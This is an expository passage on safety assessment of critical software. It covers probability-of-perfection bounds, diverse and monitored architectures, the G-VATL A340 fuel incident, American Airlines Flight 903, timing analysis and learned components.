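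Zhao and colleagues compare pure perfection and quasi-perfection using illustrative numbers, some loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. The assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 95% confident that B's development process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time. With ε set at 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 failure-free demands on B, quasi-perfection gives a system pfd below 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is worse than the 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ from pure perfection. After ten million failure-free demands, the quasi-perfection bound falls to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, while the pure-perfection bound is unchanged. All these bounds hold with at least 85% confidence. Both methods are conservative, so an assessor can use whichever gives the lower bound.

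Quasi-perfection seems to help only when the number of test demands exceeds 1/ε, which is more than ten million when ε is below 10⁻⁷. That is over 200 times the number implied by Littlewood and Rushby's practical limit on testing, which is about 46,000.

### Earlier systems from the same process

Developers often ask regulators to trust a new system because their earlier ones have not failed. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) turn this argument into a calculation by treating the new system and the earlier ones as random draws from the same development process.

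In their simplest version, every imperfect system has a pfd of 10⁻³. The assessor begins with a 5% doubt that the process has a pnp of 0.1 or better, and a 10% doubt that it has a pnp of 0.01 or better. If ten earlier systems have each handled 10,000 demands without failure, the 5% doubt falls to 2.1%. With fifty such systems, it falls to 0.05%. If each of the ten systems handles a million demands instead, the doubt is still 2.1%, because 10,000 demands were already enough to expose a pfd of 10⁻³.

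Nearly perfect systems cause the same problem here as in testing. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the fixed pfd and asked the assessor for very little else, the flawless record of ten systems raised the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. A good record makes it less likely that the process produces unreliable systems. In the worst case, the process that best explains the record makes many reliable but imperfect systems, and slightly too few perfect ones to satisfy the claim.

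To get useful results, the assessor needs further beliefs, including a firm upper limit on R, the chance that the process produces an imperfect system that passes all the tests. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a negotiation over fifty earlier systems with flawless records. A regulator who starts with 10% doubt ends with 0.12% if R is certain to be below 0.0098, but with 11% if the limit is 0.098. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on being sure that the process seldom produces imperfect systems that pass all the tests, and failure-free records can't establish that.

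Few developers will have close to fifty comparable systems, as Zhao and colleagues concede. The best case would be a product line built by one team with the same tools and methods. One product installed at many plants would be easier to find, and the model can use records from those plants to predict how long the product will run without failing. But those records don't supply the pnp for Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication, because they would give the chance that B is imperfect at a randomly chosen plant, whereas A's pfd is for one particular plant.

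### Objections to probabilities for software

Daniels and Tudor reject much of the statistics behind these calculations. Most reliability models assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program with a counter that resets to zero after reaching 65,535. It could work 65,535 times in a row and then be certain to fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each also does not show that one copy will run for a million hours.

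Rushby had already answered the more basic objection that software failures aren't random. A fault always causes a failure under certain circumstances, and those circumstances arise with some probability. Daniels and Tudor's examples raise a different problem, because the chance of failure changes as the program runs. One response is to choose demands that are separate, as Zhao and colleagues do for a reactor, but this helps less if the program carries information from one demand to the next. Salako and Muhammad cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which even small departures from independence significantly changed the results of conservative assessments.

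Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption might hold for a software interlock that uses simple logic and stores nothing between runs, and a possibly perfect channel could well be designed that way. Their objection also applies much more strongly to testing than to perfection. A program with a faulty counter is imperfect from the start, and the lower limit on a fleet's survival holds even if the chance of failure varies. But an assessor who lowered pnp after seeing that program succeed 65,535 times would be badly misled.

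DO-178C warns that meeting one of its levels does not give software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on formal methods, better requirements and the standard's record of nearly 30 years in service. Rushby and colleagues can accept all three as evidence for perfection. They add a probability, which a safety case needs in order to combine the software with other parts of the system.

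Conservative methods don't require the assessor to describe a complete distribution, but the assessor must still use judgement to state an initial probability of perfection or a confidence bound on it. A reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that assessors who were unwilling to describe a whole distribution would be more willing to supply a few points on it, since they would face the same legal consequences if they were wrong. Zhao and colleagues replied that the task was still difficult but considerably simpler, particularly because assessors no longer had to say how their beliefs about the two channels were linked. They wrote that if an assessor cannot supply even a few numbers, the safe and honest course is to refuse to speculate.

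## Monitors, false alarms and systems that cannot simply shut down

The bounds so far deal with what Littlewood and Rushby call a *failure of omission*, in which a system doesn't act when it should. Either channel of a 1-out-of-2 system can shut a reactor down, so either can also cause a *failure of commission* by shutting it down when nothing is wrong. Adding channel B makes omissions rarer but creates another source of false alarms. In some systems a false alarm is only a nuisance, while in others it is very expensive or puts people in danger.

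### From demands to rates

A demand is an event at a particular moment, whereas a false alarm can come at any time when there is no demand. Littlewood and Rushby therefore switch from probabilities per demand to rates over time. They assume that demands arise independently of one another, at an average rate d. The rate of missed demands is then d times the earlier bound on the system's pfd:

rate of missed demands ≤ d × (C + PA × PB)

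For false alarms from channel B, they use

rate of false alarms from B ≤ FB2 × PB2

PB2 is the probability that B is imperfect with respect to commission, meaning that it would sooner or later act without need. FB2 is how often it would do so if it were imperfect. This second figure is needed because A does not limit how often an imperfect B shuts down the reactor unnecessarily. Omissions required no such figure because, at worst, an imperfect B would fail whenever A failed, and A's pfd limited how often that happened.

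B needs a separate probability of perfection for each kind of failure. A channel that never acted would be perfect with respect to commission but useless for safety, and one that shut the reactor down at every opportunity would never miss a demand but would keep the plant from running. Likewise, proving that B always acts above a certain temperature does not prove that it never acts below it.

Multiplying FB2, the failure rate of the channel if it is imperfect, by PB2, the probability that it is imperfect, assumes that the assessor's beliefs about the two are independent. Littlewood and Rushby defend this only by asking why the first should depend on the second. One possible reason is that a careless team may be more likely both to leave a fault and to leave one that causes frequent failures.

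As a made-up example, suppose a reactor needs its protection system twice a year, and the system's pfd is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, as in Littlewood and Rushby's worked example. On average, the system then misses at most 4 × 10⁻⁵ demands a year, compared with about 2 × 10⁻³ for channel A alone. If PB2 is 10⁻² and an imperfect B would cause one needless shutdown a year, B adds an average of 10⁻² needless shutdowns a year. That is about five needless shutdowns for every missed demand B prevents, which is well worth accepting if a missed demand could cause a disaster.

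### Monitors that can only raise an alarm

A reactor can be shut down to a safe state, but an aircraft in flight cannot switch off its controls. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a *monitored architecture*, in which an operational channel performs all the system's functions and a monitor can only raise an alarm. After an alarm, other systems ignore the operational channel's output, so a dangerous malfunction becomes a loss of function. A larger system must then compensate for that loss. Aircraft are well suited to this because they already carry spare equipment in case hardware breaks.

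Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2006 position paper in which specialists from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe worried about relying on careful development alone for complex, critical functions. The specialists suggested adding fault tolerance, for example through diverse implementations or simple design.

The monitor takes channel B's place as the possibly perfect channel. Engineers can write it as a very small program and verify it formally, or generate it with a tool from a formal statement of the property to check. Littlewood and Rushby advise taking that property from the safety case rather than the software's detailed requirements, because a monitor that checked the requirements would miss any mistake in them.

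The operational channel works continuously, so there are no demands to count, and the bounds become

rate of undetected failures ≤ M1 + FA × PB1

rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| FA | rate at which the operational channel violates a safety requirement, leaving out failures counted in M1 |
| PB1 | probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to omission, so that it could miss a violation |
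| M1 | rate of undetected failures caused by mechanisms that the channels share, such as sensors |
| FB2 | rate of false alarms from the monitor if it is imperfect with respect to commission |
| PB2 | probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to commission |
| M2 | rate of false alarms caused by shared mechanisms |

If c1 is the worst-case cost of an undetected failure and c2 the worst-case cost of a false alarm, then

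risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

Suppose FA is 10⁻⁵ per hour, PB1 is 10⁻³ and M1 is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rate of undetected failures is then at most 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁸ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 900 times lower than without a monitor, even though the claim of perfection is modest. This bound would still not meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because M1 alone equals the target and the monitor's possible imperfection adds to it.

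False alarms are harder to control because the monitor alone causes them. Littlewood and Rushby say that either PB2 must be very small, such as 10⁻⁶, or a false alarm must do little harm. Testing can relax the requirement on PB2. If tests without a false alarm support an FB2 of 10⁻³ per hour, a PB2 of 10⁻³ gives one false alarm in a million hours, ignoring M2. In the illustration, that is still about 90 times the rate of undetected failures, so false alarms would account for most of the risk if the two were equally harmful.

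The risk formula omits the consequences of correct alarms. With an FA of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the monitor would correctly raise an alarm about once in 100,000 hours, ten times as often as it would raise a false one. After each correct alarm, the aircraft would lose a function and depend on something else to replace it. Littlewood and Rushby list recovery mechanisms as a subject for future work.

Littlewood and Rushby also drop C, the allowance for common-cause faults and linked beliefs that limited their claims for 1-out-of-2 systems. They argue that the operational channel follows detailed requirements while the monitor checks a safety property directly, so an assessor's beliefs about the two should be independent. M1 and M2 cover only shared mechanisms, which good design can make rare. The argument is reasonable if the safety property is right, but if it is wrong, the operational channel's requirements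 may contain the same mistake, because they are meant to ensure that property.

### An Airbus with fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 registered as G-VATL was about eleven hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power. Twelve minutes later, a second began to run down. The tanks feeding both engines were empty, although more than 25,000 kg of fuel remained on board. The crew saved the second engine by opening valves that let the engines share fuel, and landed safely in Amsterdam.

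Two computers managed the fuel, one as master and the other in reserve. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, concludes that the master lost two separate sets of outputs, one controlling the pumps and valves and the other carrying warnings towards the cockpit. Littlewood and Rushby's shorter account treats the two losses as a single fault. The reserve computer did not take over, possibly because its self-tests had given it a lower health rating. Another check should have shut the master down when a low-fuel warning failed to go out, but a software error had disabled that check.

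A separate unit also measured the fuel and could signal a low level. The flight warning computer was designed to ignore this signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The reserve fuel computer was still sending data, so the warning computer ignored the signal. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this rule to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could determine fuel levels more accurately. If so, a rule meant to prevent false alarms (failures of commission) led to a missed warning (a failure of omission). The shared logic belongs in M1, so perfecting the backup unit would have made no difference.

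Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the trouble much earlier. The investigation suggests that independence from the master computer mattered more. The aircraft already had warnings for failed transfers between tanks, and the first was due nearly eight hours before the engine stopped. They never reached the crew because the master computer had to send them. Even the cruder backup signal might have been enough. The tank was losing about 2,000 kg an hour towards the end, so the signal would have come some 20 to 25 minutes before the tank ran dry.

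The AAIB recommended that the backup signal should always trigger a warning. Its *Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007) also recommends that European and American regulators require independent low-fuel warnings on large aircraft. Both regulators already required a low-fuel warning on smaller aircraft and helicopters.

Inside each fuel computer, one processor checked another's commands, but their clocks were not synchronised, so they often disagreed when nothing was wrong. Before this flight, fault messages had become so common that the airline told crews not to log a single message if a reset cleared it. On this flight the pilots could not reset one of the computers, and AAIB investigators found that this caused them no additional concern. The risk formula counts the harm from missed failures and false alarms separately, but frequent false alarms can also lead people to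 ignore real ones.

### A monitor that worked as specified

On 12 May 1997, the stall warning activated on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, near West Palm Beach, Florida. The aircraft rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously hurt. During the incident, the pilots' main displays went blank for two or three seconds, leaving them with only standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

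The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains why. The computers that drew the displays checked for implausible sensor readings. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, they reset themselves and ran a self-test, to avoid showing pilots false data. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby describe a reset of an avionics data bus, whereas the Board's letter describes a reset of the display computers. On both accounts the monitor worked as specified, so proving it correct would not have prevented the blackout.

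A rule that misclassifies violent motion as bad data will blank the displays when the aircraft is moving violently, which is when pilots most need them, so the timing wasn't just bad luck. This is a good reason for c2 to be the worst-case cost of a false alarm rather than the average.

Littlewood and Rushby think a monitored architecture was probably wrong for this system. They suggest larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant data bus or checksums that would reveal corrupted data directly. The Safety Board made a narrower request for new software that would not reset the displays during an upset and, in the meantime, a notice telling pilots that such a reset could happen.

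### Why a property can be reliable but not perfect

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties it checks. They reject widening the definition of perfection to include the property, because a property is a model of the outside world and may fit some situations better than others. The 40-degree rule, for example, may work well in ordinary flight but fails in an upset. The multiplication is valid only if perfection is the same for every event, so the fit between a property and the danger it stands for has to be measured as reliability.

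Their bounds contain no term for this fit, but it is easy to add one. Let m be the fraction of the operational channel's dangerous failures that do not violate the monitored property. Then

rate of undetected failures ≤ M1 + FA × (m + PB1)

In the earlier illustration, an m of 1% would raise the bound from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a better proof of the monitor would hardly lower the new bound.

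Estimating m raises the same difficulty as two fallible programs do. Engineers might deliberately insert faults and find that the property reveals 99% of them. But if the operational channel tends to fail in situations that the property describes badly, the monitor will miss far more than 1% of the channel's real failures.

False alarms need an extra term too. For Flight 903, that term would be the rate at which A300s roll faster than 40 degrees per second while their sensors are working properly. Designers could reduce that rate by raising the threshold, but then more bad data would reach the pilots.

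### Cheaper operational channels

Aircraft guidance already counts monitors towards a system's assurance. ARP4754, which the Society of Automotive Engineers published in 1996, grades systems by the assurance they need, with Level A the highest. According to Littlewood and Rushby, it suggests that a Level A system can consist of a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor. Developers can then concentrate their most demanding work on the monitor, which is the simpler channel. Littlewood and Rushby offer their bounds as a formal basis for such rules.

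The bounds also show how much the rule requires of the monitor. If the operational channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, FA × PB1 falls to 10⁻⁹ only when PB1 is 10⁻⁴, the most optimistic value in the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible (10⁻² to 10⁻⁴). M1 and m must also be small enough, and a Level A rating does not ensure that the monitor checks a good property.

### Missed deadlines

Some systems that must keep running can use two working channels instead of a monitor. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (2010), Burns and Littlewood consider continuous control systems, such as fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a correct answer is useless if it comes too late. Channel A runs all the software, and its developers estimate running times by measurement. Channel B runs only the critical tasks on a much simpler operating system, and its developers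 use mathematical analysis to show that it will never miss a deadline. A timing failure occurs only if both channels miss the same deadline, so

rate of timing failures ≤ FA × PB

where FA is now the rate at which channel A misses deadlines and PB is the probability that B could ever miss one.

Burns and Littlewood argue that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels should be independent here because the channels' timing analyses share almost no assumptions. They therefore need no allowance like C. But they also assume that the deadlines are right, and they count faults such as infinite loops as functional failures, so other parts of the safety case must still account for most of what C would have covered.

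Timing suits a claim of perfection better than most properties because "finish within the deadline" is easy to state and a tester can easily see whether a program has done it. Where the deadline for safety is longer than the one for good performance, channel B can use the longer one, which strengthens the case for its perfection.

Even so, the analysis can be wrong. In 1994, researchers published a proof about message delays on the CAN bus, a communication system used in cars, and manufacturers relied on the analysis in at least 20 million vehicles. In 2007, other researchers found a flaw that could make its results too optimistic. Burns and Littlewood report that the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines, because real systems have slack. A channel may therefore be perfect even if the proof about it is mistaken.

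They suggest that PB could be below 10⁻³, and possibly below 10⁻⁴, and that the whole system could reasonably achieve fewer than 10⁻⁷ timing failures per hour. That limit is a hundred times higher than the target of 10⁻⁹. With a PB of 10⁻³, channel A would need a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and supporting that figure would take more than five years of failure-free testing on one machine. With a PB of 10⁻⁴, about six months would be enough.

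### Learned components

Littlewood and Rushby end by proposing to extend their work to adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own behaviour while in use. Certifiers at the time considered such techniques unacceptable. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby describe autonomous systems driven by machine learning as a new challenge for safety cases, and call for more rigorous, deductive arguments.

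The bounds for a monitored architecture do not depend on how engineers built the operational channel, so in principle it could be a neural network. The assessor would need a value for FA from tests that resemble real use, and fresh evidence whenever the network changed. The monitor is the harder part, because its perfection is believable only if the safety property can be stated simply.

If a drone with a learned controller must stay inside a fixed area, a monitor could use a separate satellite receiver to compare the drone's position with a map. Engineers could plausibly verify such a small program. Monitoring a car that must not hit pedestrians is much harder, because the monitor has to locate the pedestrians. If it uses the same cameras and the same learned perception as the driving system, it will miss the same people. If that perception caused a dangerous failure once in a million hours,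 M1 would be at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, and no proof about the rest of the monitor could reduce it. A separate radar could lower M1, but the monitor would then be checking for solid objects instead of pedestrians, and its value would depend on how often that substitute failed.
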